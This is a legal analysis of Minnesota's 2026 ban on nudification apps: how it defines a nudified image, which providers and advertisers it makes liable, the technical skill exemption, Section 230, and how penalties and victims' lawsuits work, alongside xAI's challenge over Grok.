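The order of events does not suggest that legislators wrote the Minnesota bill in response to the Grok episode, although some coverage discusses the two together. Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), for example, goes straight from the bill's penalties to the images on X.

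The bill dates from February 2025, nearly 11 months before the surge on X. xAI added "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok that August. Molly Kelley, one of the women who later testified, had been working on the bill since early 2025, according to RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps*. The first version already included the central idea of making providers prevent the images and the figure of $500,000 for each use.

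Even the wording that best fits Grok, which covers generated images and companies that nudify images for a user, comes from the Senate amendment of April 2025. The main changes made in 2026, such as the exemption for tools that require skill and the ban on advertising, have no obvious connection to Grok.

RAINN also kept to its earlier case at first. Its letter to the House commerce committee, filed with Mohamed's in February 2026, was nearly the same as the one it had sent to senators 11 months earlier. Johnson replaced a comparison to cocaine with one to methamphetamine but did not mention Grok, although the surge on X had begun seven weeks earlier.

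The argument that Grok helped the bill pass is stronger. The House version had made no progress since March 2025 but began to advance on February 17, 2026, about five weeks after X's second set of restrictions. Both chambers had passed it by the end of April. Legislators had just seen a mainstream product do what they had heard dedicated apps were doing, and by late March the testimony they received included the estimate of 3 million images.

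But part of the long delay was the break between sessions, and the bill also had a new chief author in the House. The commerce committee heard directly from three women whose case did not involve X. The nearly unanimous votes do not show which of these mattered most, because any of them could have persuaded members.

Most likely, the Minnesota women and their allies brought about the law, and Grok made it more urgent and harder to oppose. The bill might well have passed in 2026 without Grok.

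Grok has become more prominent since then because xAI is the company challenging the law. Much of the evidence against Grok in the attorney general's brief dates from after the governor signed the bill on May 7, so it could not have influenced the vote. This later evidence includes the Arkansas suits, the British politician's suit and xAI's enforcement figures.

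## What counts as a nudified image

Minnesota's definition of "nudify" mentions neither sex nor nudity. It depends on which parts of the body a picture shows and whose they appear to be. As the Minnesota Legislature enacted it, the definition has four conditions, and an image or video must meet all of them:

- someone altered or generated it;
- it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of the person did not show;
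- the person is identifiable; and
- it is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the part belongs to that person.

The state's lawyers often describe the law as a ban on AI tools, although the definition does not mention AI.

### Comparing the result with an original

The definition requires comparing a tool's output with an original, whether the tool alters a photo or generates a new picture. This is usually easy because the original is the photo the user uploaded.

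Face swaps are harder to classify. For example, a user might take a woman's face from a photo and put it on a performer's body in a pornographic video. An amendment that the Minnesota Senate (2025) published for a hearing on February 19, 2025 compared the result with "the original unaltered image or video". A provider could have argued that the original was the pornographic video, which already showed intimate parts. By April the text referred instead to "an original" image "of an identifiable individual", so a court can now compare the result with the photo of the woman's face, which showed no intimate part.

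In other cases, the user uploads no photo. A user might type the name of a famous actress into a tool whose model learned her face from its training pictures. On a narrow reading, the resulting nude has no original, so it is not nudified. On a broad reading, "an original" can be any real photo of her that does not show the part, and such a photo almost always exists. The broad reading suits the law's purpose better, but the wording does not settle which reading is correct. This ambiguity matters less for people who are not famous, since a model is unlikely to have learned their faces and the user has to supply a photo.

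The comparison also leaves out some serious abuse. If a man uses a tool to turn a real nude photo of a former partner into a video of her having sex, the video may show no intimate part that the photo did not. It would then fall outside the definition, which, unlike the 2023 deepfake statutes, does not mention sexual acts. A degrading picture in which the victim stays clothed would also fall outside it. The Minnesota Attorney General cites the British politician's lawsuit over fake images of her being chloroformed and prepared for sexual assault. Such an image would count as nudified in Minnesota only if it exposed one of the listed parts.

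### The list of intimate parts

The bill had a much shorter list when Senator Maye Quade introduced it. That version took its definition of "intimate parts" from the 2023 civil deepfake statute: the genitals, pubic area, anus and nipple. The criminal deepfake statute also lists these parts, and it requires the nipple to be "partially or fully exposed".

The enacted law borrows its list of body parts from section 609.341, subdivision 5, part of the state's criminal law on sexual contact. The list, in the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), covers the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being". This list begins with "includes", while the older list begins with "means", so a court could add a part that the legislature did not name.

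The February 2025 amendment proposed the switch, and the Senate's judiciary committee approved it on March 28. The Minnesota Senate recorded a voice vote but no reason for the change. The committee's approval came nine months before the surge of bikini pictures on X.

The longer list closes some loopholes. Under the short one, a fake of a woman's bare buttocks might not have counted, since buttocks were not on the list. An app could also have stayed outside the definition by blurring the nipples on a woman's bare breasts. Most pictures of women in bikinis or underwear would not have counted either. They are much more likely to count now, because swimwear and underwear usually leave the inner thighs and part of the breasts or buttocks bare. The images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits that Grok still produced after X tightened its rules could count for the same reason.

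But legislators took the list from a law about touching. It is serious for a stranger to touch someone's inner thigh, but a picture that shows an inner thigh may just be of a person in running shorts. Read literally, the definition covers a clothing shop's tool that takes a customer's photo of herself in jeans and realistically shows her in a swimsuit.

xAI objects that the law reaches images with no nudity in them. The state accepts that it does. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the purpose is to stop tools from showing intimate parts that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world in a particular image". The brief contrasts a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a person photographed in full clothing whom a tool then shows in a Speedo. On the state's reading, the law covers only the second picture. It likewise does not apply to an ordinary photograph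 of someone who went topless in public.

The two sides therefore agree that altering an image to show a clothed person in swimwear can be nudification, but xAI argues in its free-speech challenge that the state may not forbid it.

The meaning of "depict" is still somewhat unclear, but the more sensible reading is that a body part is depicted when some of its skin is visible. The introduced bill used "reveal", which suggests uncovering, while "depict" could include a breast whose shape is visible under fabric. That broader reading would defeat the law, because a photo of a woman in a tight sweater would already depict her breasts, and a tool that removed the sweater would add nothing new.

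Even that reading has an awkward result if the original photo shows a woman in a bikini and a tool removes only the top. The provider could argue that the original already depicted her breasts, since part of them was visible. A court would probably reject the argument, because few edits are closer to what the legislature wanted to stop. The short list would have avoided the problem by naming the nipple.

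### Who is identifiable

The definition of "identifiable individual" in the April 2026 text of the Minnesota Legislature's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) closely follows the test in the 2023 civil deepfake statute and can be met in two ways.

The first requirement is that someone can identify the person from the image itself. The picture need not include a face, since a tattoo, a scar or a familiar bedroom may be enough. The person need not be recognizable to the public, only to one acquaintance or to the victim herself. This low threshold protects women whose abusers crop out their faces, but it also means that a provider often cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it is identifiable.

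The second way is through "personal information displayed in connection with the image", such as a name in a caption. The text does not resolve whether that information must be on display when the tool makes the image. A user might have a tool undress a photo of a woman with her head cropped out, then post the result a week later with her full name. The law defines nudifying as a "process", which suggests that a court should judge the image at the moment the tool makes it. Otherwise a company's liability would depend on a caption that someone else wrote later. But the harm to the woman is the same whether her name was added before or after.

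### The realism test

The fourth condition depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so it does not matter whether the picture fooled anyone. The provider cannot use as a defense the fact that the user who typed the request knows the body is invented.

A reasonable person's belief could depend on the picture alone or also on what surrounds it. A flawless fake nude with the words "AI-generated" printed across the bottom would meet the test if judged by its looks, but a reasonable person who read the label would not believe that the body was the woman's own. If labels count, the operator of a nudify app could escape the law by labeling every picture. The phrase "so realistic" suggests judging by looks, and a court that considers the law's purpose would probably do so too.

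The law's text has no exception for parody or satire. But the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) argued that the ban "implicitly exempts" both. That brief, dated July 31, opposed xAI's request for an emergency order. The state's longer brief, two weeks later, replaced "implicitly" with "fully". Both briefs cite the Supreme Court's description of parody as something that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person, and conclude that a parody can never be realistic enough to meet the fourth condition.

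This works for crude or absurd pictures, but less well for satire that looks like a photograph, where readers get the joke from the setting, the caption or the news. To exempt those pictures, a court would have to consider context, and then it is hard to see why it should not also consider a label on a fake nude. The Supreme Court's test also depends on whether people would take a statement as fact, while the Minnesota test depends only on whether the body part seems to belong to the person. For example, a reader may know that a politician never wrestled a bear and still assume that the bare chest in the picture is his.

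### No condition about consent or sharing

Under section 325E.91, an image can count as nudified even if the person shown asked for it and nobody else ever sees it. The section differs from the 2023 deepfake statutes on both points.

According to xAI's complaint, Maye Quade said that covering consensual images was intentional. The complaint dates her remark to February 19, 2026, but the year should probably be 2025. The Minnesota Senate's *Agenda for Wednesday, February 19, 2025* (2025) lists her bill for a judiciary committee hearing that day, and the Senate took no action on it in February 2026.

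HF 5114, a May 2026 proposal to make nudifying a crime for individuals, used the same definition of "nudify" but took consent into account. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site track.mn, the offense would have applied only to people who knew, or had reason to know, that the subject had not agreed. The maximum penalty would have been two years in prison and a $4,000 fine.

There is a good practical reason to treat providers differently from users. Someone who nudifies a colleague's photo knows whether she agreed, but a company running an automated service receives only a photo and a request, and can't easily find out who is pictured or whether she consented. If consent were a defense, the company could add a checkbox for users to tick and keep operating as before.

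The Minnesota Attorney General also argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one, and that a couple can do the same with each other's consent. On this view, the law takes away one technology but leaves people free to make the picture some other way. In its brief, the state compares the law to a federal ban on breaking DVD copy protection. When challengers to that ban said it would stop a teacher from extracting a clip for class, the court answered that she could play the disc and fast-forward.

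The comparison holds for someone who just wants a nude photo, but a camera can record only the body a person has now. A woman who has had a breast removed cannot use a photo of herself to see how a reconstruction might look.

xAI argues that the state's interest in pictures that someone makes and keeps is different from its interest in pictures that someone shares. The attorney general replies that Grok disseminates the image by delivering it to the user, and that this immediately injures the victim's dignity and privacy. That reply is persuasive when the user is a stranger or a colleague, but not when the user is the person in the picture, because the tool has shown her body to nobody else.

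### Seven test images

In each of the following cases an automated tool makes the image, and the technical skill exemption does not apply.

| Image | New intimate part? | Identifiable? | Realistic? | Nudified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate undressed from a prom photo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague in office clothes put in a bikini | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A male politician made shirtless in a satirical picture | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
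| A cartoon nude of a real person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A photorealistic nude of a wholly invented person | No original | No | No real person to believe it of | No |
| An adult who undresses herself in her own photo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A medical illustration made from a patient's photo | Depends on the photo | Depends on the crop | Depends on the style | Unclear |

Legislators most clearly had in mind images of classmates. Material before the House commerce committee in February 2026 described boys in several states who had used nudification apps on photos of girls at events such as school proms. Such a picture counts as a nudified image whether the boy shares it at school or keeps it to himself.

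Whether the colleague's picture counts as nudified depends largely on the swimwear. A typical bikini shows the inner thighs and part of the breasts, which her office clothes covered. A picture of her in a wetsuit that covers her to the knee would probably not count, even if she found it humiliating.

xAI gave the example of an image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The law does not limit "breast" to women, but people seldom use the word for a man's chest, and a court might decline to. The short list would also have covered the image, since a shirtless man has an exposed nipple. The state has not argued that men's chests fall outside the law. It answers that the image is acceptable as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, and it suggests using a program like Photoshop instead. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that the law fully exempts parody, which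 would allow the image even if someone made it with an automatic tool such as Grok.

A cartoon is an easier case because nobody would believe that a drawing in flat colors records the person's actual body, even if the face is a perfect likeness. A tool that imitates oil painting in fine detail could produce a more borderline image.

A picture of an invented person does not meet the definition, whatever it shows, because there is no original photo and no real person to identify. A chance resemblance to a real woman should not change that, because she is not the person depicted. If a user deliberately captions the picture with a real woman's name, the caption may make her identifiable, but the provider could still argue that the tool did not start from an image of her.

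Neither xAI nor the state disputes that the law covers an adult who edits her own photo. xAI treats this as a defect, and the state defends it. She would be unlikely to sue the company, but the attorney general can seek penalties without a complaint from her.

The medical illustration may or may not count as nudified, depending on how it is made. Suppose a surgeon photographs a patient's bare chest and a tool shows the likely result of an operation. Her breast was already visible in the original, so the picture is probably not nudified. If the tool starts from a photo of her in a blouse and produces a realistic picture with her face in it, the picture meets all four conditions. Cropping out her face may not be enough to change that, because she could recognize her own scar, but a plain diagram would fail the realism test. xAI complains that the law has no exception for images of medical,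 scientific or educational value. The state does not claim that one exists, but answers that people may still create such images with other technology.

### Whose interpretation counts

The attorney general's readings carry some weight in the federal case because a federal court asked to strike down a whole state law must consider any narrower interpretation that the state's courts or the enforcing agency have offered. The court does not have to adopt an interpretation that the law's wording cannot support.

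Only Minnesota's state courts can settle what the definition means. In a footnote to its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's office asks the federal court to look for narrower readings of "intimate part" that the Minnesota Supreme Court has given or might give. If state law is unclear, the office proposes that the federal court send the question to the Minnesota Supreme Court. A ruling that the term covers only bare skin, or only women's breasts, would remove some of the definition's odder results.

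Until then, a company cannot safely rely on the state's assurances about parody. Even if the attorney general decides not to pursue a satirical picture, the politician in it could sue, and the judge would start from the law's text.

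## Who is liable and which tools are exempt

A nudified image does not break the Minnesota law by itself. Someone must also have violated one of three prohibitions, which the Minnesota Legislature placed in subdivision 2 of section 325E.91:

- A person who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not allow a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image or video (the "allow" clause).
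- That person must not nudify an image or video on behalf of a user (the "on behalf" clause).
- Nobody may advertise or promote a service that does these things (the advertising ban).

The law puts no duty on a person who only uses a nudify app to make an image. But a user who recommends the app to friends could violate section 325E.91, because the advertising ban applies to everyone, whether or not they are paid.

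A provider may violate the law before any nudified image exists. The "allow" clause lists access and download alongside use, so letting someone download an undressing app in order to nudify a photo may be enough, even if they never open it. The attorney general could act at that point, but nobody could sue, because only a person shown in a nudified image can do so.

When a web service receives a photo and returns a fake nude, both clauses about providers seem to apply, because the user has used the service to nudify the photo and the company's computers have nudified it on the user's behalf. Only the "allow" clause could apply to a program that runs entirely on the user's own computer.

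### What "allow" means

xAI reads the law as imposing strict liability, and the Minnesota Attorney General quotes its objection to a "strict-liability regime with no scienter requirement" (scienter means guilty knowledge). On that reading, if people tried 10,000 times to undress someone with a general-purpose image tool and its filters stopped 9,990 of those attempts, the company would have committed ten violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $500,000, even though it forbids nudification. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, also treats the law as strict liability, and writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes AI companies liable.

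Much in the law's text supports xAI's position. The prohibitions do not include a word such as "knowingly", although both of Minnesota's 2023 deepfake statutes require knowledge. The law has no safe harbor (a rule that protects a company if it takes specified precautions). It also omits the March 2026 proposal to spare providers from victims' lawsuits if they fixed a fault within ten days.

According to xAI's complaint, Senator Michael Kreun, a Republican, asked about companies that make their best efforts to prevent nudification, probably at the Senate judiciary committee's hearing in February 2025. The enacted law has no exception for such companies. Kreun attended the meeting on March 28, 2025, when the committee amended the bill. The only change detailed in the minutes of that discussion concerned the fund for civil penalties.

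A safe harbor would not have been unusual. A Minnesota Senate proposal on children's use of social media included one for "good-faith technological efforts", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings. The summary calls the senator behind the proposal "Croon", probably a mishearing of Kreun.

The argument against strict liability rests on the word "allow," which usually means to permit something or to fail to prevent it. Neither meaning fits a company that took every reasonable precaution. If legislators had wanted providers to be liable for every result, they could have banned operating a service that nudifies. Courts also tend to prefer a reading that avoids constitutional doubts, and punishing a company over content it did not know about raises such doubts.

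A court that accepted this argument would still have to decide how much fault to require. It might require proof that the company knew users were getting past its filters, or only that it had failed to take reasonable care. Under the second standard, a careless company could be liable even if it did not know.

The main obstacle to either approach is the "on behalf" clause, which does not contain the word "allow". When Grok returns an edited photo, xAI's own system has done the editing, so strict liability is the better reading for services that make images on their own computers. xAI could reply that it acts on behalf of a user only when it means to do what the user asks, and that it meant to refuse, but that strains the clause's wording. The question is closer for downloadable software.

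The state's lawyers cited xAI's own figures on illegal uses of Grok and argued that the company cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". They have not proposed a milder reading of "allow", although the court would have to consider one. Their argument is about fault, so if it is right, xAI might lose even under a reading that requires fault, but it would not work against a company with a much better record.

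No court has settled the point. The district judge refused to block the law in September, ruling that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and leaving the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The appeals court later put the law on hold in a single sentence, without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

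The uncertainty affects what companies offer, because if every mistake is a violation, the safest course is to disable more than the law forbids. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. The Minnesota Attorney General argues that compliance is a small burden on xAI, because xAI admits that it can selectively disable the image-editing feature. But a company that disables editing for all photos of people also stops users from repairing old family pictures, which the law permits.

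### The technical skill exemption

None of the three prohibitions applies to a service that requires "the technical skill of a user" to nudify an image. The Minnesota Legislature defined technical skill as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator who directs, shapes or controls the output.

This definition fits editing by hand. A person who uses ordinary editing software to put a convincing nude body into a photograph has to find or paint the body, match the skin tone and light, and hide the joins. Someone who types "remove her clothes" does none of that. The skill must also go into the output, so the effort of installing a program should not count. The tool itself must require the skill, so a one-click app is not exempt just because an expert uses it.

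The exemption protects software that people use mostly for other purposes, and whose makers usually cannot see what customers do on their computers. The Minnesota Attorney General's July brief concludes from the exemption that the law targets tools that "automate the creation of images and videos". The August brief adds that viewers could more easily recognize images made in Photoshop as fake. That is a poor reason for the exemption, because an obviously fake picture does not meet the definition of "nudify". Speed and scale are better reasons, since a skilled retoucher may need hours to make one convincing picture, while an automated service can make thousands in that time for people with no skill.

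The wording may also help some companies the drafters did not have in mind. If an AI tool's filters are so strong that only an expert can get a nude image out of it, after many carefully worded attempts, its owner could argue that the tool requires "individualized technological skill" to nudify and is therefore exempt. The law otherwise lacks protection for companies with excellent safeguards.

A court might well reject the argument, since the expert uses his skill to defeat the filter and the model still draws the body. The argument also weakens once the expert posts his method online, because anyone can then copy it. But he is directing the output in some sense, and the definition covers technological as well as artistic skill.

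### When editing software gains an AI button

Many editing programs combine manual tools with AI features. Photoshop's Generative Fill, for example, introduced in 2023, lets a user select part of a picture and type what should appear there. Suppose such a program gains a feature that can replace clothing with a realistic nude body, and its filters do not block this use.

Once an update adds a button that nudifies an image, the program as a whole no longer requires skill to do so. On a strict reading, its maker would lose the exemption entirely, and could be liable even for a fake that someone painted by hand in the program using tools that were exempt before the update.

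A court can avoid this result by treating the AI feature as a separate piece of software. The exemption covers any "software, program, or other service", which is broad enough to describe a single feature, so the AI feature could lose the exemption while the manual tools kept it. This reading fits the purpose of the law much better. It also works for add-ons, because a company that sells an AI plug-in for another company's editing program owns and controls the plug-in, and the maker of the main program may have had no part in it.

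Some work would still fall in between. For example, a user might generate a rough body with AI and spend three hours correcting the hands, shadows and skin. If the rough version was already realistic enough to meet the definition, the violation happened before he began correcting it, even if he could argue that the realistic result needed his skill.

### Section 230 and whose content it is

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws, so where it applies it can defeat a victim's lawsuit or a civil case by the attorney general. But a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of that information, so Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for it.

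A 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com shows how courts have drawn this line. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and fair-housing groups sued. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions and answers, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. Section 230 did protect an open comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

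An AI image tool resembles the comments box in that the user chooses the photo and decides what to ask for. But it seems closer to the questionnaire, because the company's system supplies the part that makes the result illegal. A search engine finds nude pictures that other people posted, while the body in a nudified image did not exist until the model generated it.

The state's argument that xAI is not speaking when Grok makes a picture weakens its position on Section 230. The Minnesota Attorney General contends that Grok only helps users generate their own content, and points out that xAI's complaint refers to images "that users create". If the images are entirely the users' content, xAI has the main element of a Section 230 defense. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), one of the rulings the state cites on this point, the court held that Section 230 protected a website.

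xAI has the opposite difficulty. The more it attributes the images to its users, the weaker its claim that the law restricts the company's own speech.

The state could avoid the contradiction by arguing that its law does not treat xAI as a publisher. The state says in its brief that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a tool can have a certain feature, and cites a Florida ruling that an AI chatbot app was a product whose maker could face a product liability suit. Under this theory, it would not matter whose content the picture is. The argument is stronger when a tool delivers a picture privately to one user than when X displays that picture publicly, which looks much more like publishing.

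Subdivision 7 is headed "Immunity" but grants none of its own, and it does not resolve any of this. It leaves the protections and liabilities of Section 230 as they are, which they would have been anyway, since a state cannot change a federal law. It also requires courts to interpret the Minnesota law "in a manner consistent with federal law", which could matter in a close case. For example, it gives a court a reason not to read "allow" as covering a website that merely hosts what others have uploaded.

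In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed X Corp.'s Section 230 challenge to Minnesota's separate law on political deepfakes. According to FindLaw, she ruled that the company lacked standing to bring the challenge before anyone had enforced the law against it. The ruling left open whether Section 230 protects a platform that carries deepfakes, and a company may have to wait until someone sues it to get an answer.

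The International Center for Law & Economics' *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes* discusses that political law. In it, Kristian Stout said that courts have held for nearly three decades that platforms are not liable for their users' speech. His point applies well to a social network where someone posts a fake made elsewhere, but less well to the company whose model made the fake.

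### From nudify apps to photo editors

The table shows how the rules apply to seven actors, assuming in each case that someone has ended up with a nudified image.

| Actor | Main rule at issue | Technical skill exemption | Section 230 defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudify app | All three prohibitions | No | Weak |
| General-purpose image tool whose filters a user defeats | "Allow" and "on behalf" clauses | Arguable | Disputed |
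| App store that lists a nudify app | Advertising ban | No | Strong for the listing |
| Ad network that carries ads for a nudify app | Advertising ban | No | Strong for customers' ads |
| Host of downloadable open-weight models | "Allow" clause | Doubtful | Strong for others' uploads |
| Business building on another company's image model | "Allow" and "on behalf" clauses | No | Disputed |
| Photo editor who makes fakes by hand for clients | "On behalf" clause | Doubtful | None |

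The owner of a dedicated nudify app is liable under any reading of "allow" because the owner intends people to nudify images with it. A line in the terms of service telling users to get consent is no defense. The owner also violates the advertising ban by promoting the app.

If a court requires fault, a company's liability for a general-purpose tool could depend on how quickly it fixes gaps in its filters. For example, a user might find a phrase on Monday that gets past the filters, which the company learns of on Tuesday and blocks on Wednesday. Under strict liability, the company would be liable for every nudified image from Monday onward, but under a rule of reasonable care, it might be liable for none. A company that left the phrase working for three months would be liable under either rule.

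The operator of an **app store** owns and controls the store, but it does not own the apps that other developers sell there. People use the store to obtain a nudify app and then use the app to nudify, so the "allow" clause does not fit well. The state could argue that the operator controls an app because it can remove it, but that would be a very broad reading of "controls". The advertising ban is a greater risk, especially if the store includes the app in a list of recommendations. Section 230 should protect the operator from liability for a description the developer wrote, but probably not for praise written by the operator's own staff.

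The advertising ban most obviously concerns the **ad network**. RAINN told legislators that nudification services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". A service that buys such an ad clearly violates the ban. The network that displays the ad may also be promoting the service, and the ban does not require the network to have known what the service did. But the service wrote the ad, so the network has a good Section 230 defense.

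The advertising ban has another problem when the product is a general-purpose tool, because it depends on what the service does, not on what the ad shows. Davis and Pampuch's summary for the Minnesota House likewise describes it as a ban on promoting any site or program that allows a user to nudify. Taken literally, it would forbid an ad showing birthday cards if the tool that made the cards could also nudify a photo. In defending the law as a whole, the Minnesota Attorney General cites two rulings from the early 1980s that upheld restrictions on advertising drug paraphernalia. Applied to the advertising ban, those rulings would support banning ads for undressing apps, but would hardly support banning an ad that shows only birthday cards.

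Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that people can run and adapt them on their own computers. The **host** of such models controls a website from which users download software, and downloading is one of the acts the "allow" clause mentions. A host can hardly know why someone wants a general-purpose image model, but the purpose is plain if the uploader has labeled an adapted version as a tool for undressing women. Even then, the host can invoke Section 230 by arguing that the file is information someone else provided.

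The developer who made and published the model has no such defense for its own work. It could argue instead that it no longer controls the downloaded copies and so cannot "allow" what people do with them. That argument is fair for a general model but weak for one the developer built to nudify, since it chose to distribute it. The exemption is unlikely to help either of them, because setting up a model at home may take some technical knowledge, but using it after that only takes typing a request. The law does not apply to a person who downloads a model and uses it alone, because he is only a user.

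When a business builds on another company's image model, both may be providers. For example, if a small firm sells an app for trying on clothes that sends each customer's photo to a larger company's model, the firm controls the app and the larger company controls the service behind it. The law does not define "user", so the larger company's user could be the firm, the customer or both. The law also has no rule for dividing responsibility between the two companies. They can decide by contract which of them finally bears the cost, but not whom the victim or the state may sue.

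The small firm could have the better Section 230 defense of the two, since it can argue that the larger company's model provided the picture. It would lose that advantage if its own instructions to the model, or its choice to turn off a filter, helped produce the nudity.

A **professional photo editor** who makes a fake for herself in a manual editing program is only a user, and the program's maker is exempt. But if she runs a website where clients send in photos of women they know, and she turns each one into a nude by hand, she controls a service and nudifies images on behalf of its users. The exemption covers services that require the technical skill "of a user", and her clients need none, so on that wording she is liable despite her own skill.

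She could point out that the definition of technical skill refers to a "human creator", and that she is both a human creator and a user of the editing program. The state's briefs give her some support because they describe the law as a ban on automated tools. But the law's text does not mention automation, and it makes no difference to the woman in the picture whether a model or a retoucher invented her body.

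## Penalties, victims' lawsuits and enforcement

A provider that breaks the Minnesota law can face a penalty case from the state attorney general and a lawsuit from the person in the image. The law sets a civil penalty "not to exceed $500,000 for each unlawful access, download, or use", so a court may order far less. News reports have often misstated this amount. MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* describes a flat $500,000 fine each time a person uses the technology. FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026) reports damages of "at least $500,000". The bill as introduced set a minimum, but the law does not. FOX 9 also presents the money as damages a victim could win in a lawsuit, but the penalty goes to the state.

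Hodsdon (2026) points out in *2026 Session Law Updates*, a summary of new laws for police, that the law does not create a crime. Officers therefore cannot arrest anyone under section 325E.91.

### The attorney general's powers

Section 325E.91 lets the attorney general enforce the ban under section 8.31, a general statute on unlawful business practices (Minnesota Statutes, *8.31 Additional Duties of Attorney General*, 2025). It has no enforcement procedure of its own.

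The attorney general can investigate once there is reasonable ground to believe that someone has violated the law or is about to. The office can then demand written answers within 20 days, and documents or sworn testimony on at least 15 days' notice. It can do this without filing a lawsuit or getting a judge's permission, but it has to go to court if the company refuses. Much of the evidence in a nudification case is on the provider's servers, including users' requests, payment records and the results of filter tests, and a victim has no comparable power to obtain it before suing.

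The case may end in an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop that can include a payment. A district court must approve it. The company admits nothing, but breaking the promise is contempt of court.

If the attorney general sues instead, the court can order the company to stop, impose a penalty, and award damages to people the violation injured. Victims could therefore receive compensation without hiring a lawyer. The court can also appoint an administrator to monitor a business or wind it up, a remedy that would suit cases against a dedicated nudify app with an office in the state.

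The ordinary penalty under section 8.31 is at most $25,000, a twentieth of the maximum for nudification. The smaller penalty may apply to some violations because the law sets the larger one per unlawful access, download or use. A company that runs an advertisement for a nudify app violates the advertising ban even if nobody clicks on the ad, but there may then be none of these to count. The state could try to trace later uses back to the advertisement and, if that failed, ask for the ordinary penalty.

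### How a court might set the sum

Neither statute lists factors for setting the amount of a penalty. Section 8.31 leaves its own penalty "to be determined by the court". In other consumer protection cases, American courts have looked at whether the defendant acted in good faith, how much harm it did, what it gained and what it can afford to pay. They have also asked how large a penalty would make people take the law seriously.

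Those factors could allow judges some of the leniency that the law's text leaves out. A judge could impose only a token penalty on a company that blocked nearly every attempt and fixed the remaining gap within a day. An operator who advertised an undressing app and kept the profits could face a penalty much nearer the maximum.

The amount per violation matters as much as the number of violations:

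| Violations | At the $500,000 maximum | At $25,000 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $250,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $500 million | $25 million | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 million |

A general-purpose tool could quickly reach the penalties in the lower rows of the table. The New York Times attributed 1.8 million sexualized images of women to Grok. The Minnesota law was not yet in force, but if it had been and one in a thousand of those images had violated it, the maximum penalty would have been $900 million.

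A court is unlikely to order a $50 billion penalty. Reader's Digest sent nearly 18 million sweepstakes mailings that broke a Federal Trade Commission order. In 1981, a federal appeals court treated each letter as a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $10,000, so the theoretical total was about $179 billion. The court upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

The Eighth Amendment also limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines, a ban the Supreme Court has applied to the states since 2019. A defendant could challenge a penalty grossly out of proportion to the wrong, even one below the statutory maximum.

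The maximum still matters despite these limits. It affects what a company will agree to in a settlement, and a small developer can't safely count on a judge to set a lower penalty. Ten fakes could cost such a firm up to $5 million, which may be more than the business is worth.

### Counting accesses, downloads and uses

Suppose one user downloads an app once, opens it five times and makes three nudified images. The maximum penalty is $1.5 million if only the three images count as violations, and $4.5 million if every listed act counts, which makes nine violations (one download, five accesses and three uses). No court has decided which count is right.

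The wording favors the higher count because the penalty applies to "each unlawful access, download, or use", which names three acts. But a provider could argue that these are three ways of committing one wrong, and that the state should not collect three penalties for a single fake.

A third reading falls between the two. The law forbids a provider from letting someone access a service *to nudify* an image, so opening the app just to look at the price list may not be unlawful. If the user made all three images in one sitting and did nothing improper on the other four occasions, there would be five violations: one download, one access and three uses. The maximum penalty would then be $2.5 million.

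If every act counts, the owner of a website could face a smaller penalty than the owner of an app for the same three images, because a website has no download to count. Counting only images avoids this odd difference, but it leaves the words "access" and "download" with little effect, and courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. It would also mean that an undressing app's owner faced no penalty of this kind if someone downloaded the app to use on a classmate's photo but the police took his phone before he made anything.

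Even the meaning of "use" is uncertain, because one request may produce four versions of the same fake, or fakes of six classmates from one group photo. The natural reading is that each request counts as one use, however many pictures or victims result. A court that gave more weight to the harm might count each victim as a separate use.

The dispute matters most in small cases. For an app with a dozen customers, tripling the count could determine whether the owner settles or contests the case. With 100,000 images, even the lowest count produces a maximum penalty that almost no company could pay, and the judge would have to choose a sensible total anyway.

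### The victim's own lawsuit

A person shown in a nudified image can sue the violator without waiting for the attorney general to act. Victims can recover up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and reasonable attorney fees. The court can also order the provider to stop.

A woman might lose $9,000 in wages and spend $3,000 on therapy after a colleague uses an app to undress her in a photo. If a jury values her mental anguish at $38,000, her actual damages are $50,000, and the court can award up to $150,000 in compensatory damages. If it awards the full $150,000, plus $100,000 in punitive damages and $60,000 for her lawyers, the app's owner owes $310,000. The state could separately seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for the same image, none of which would go to her.

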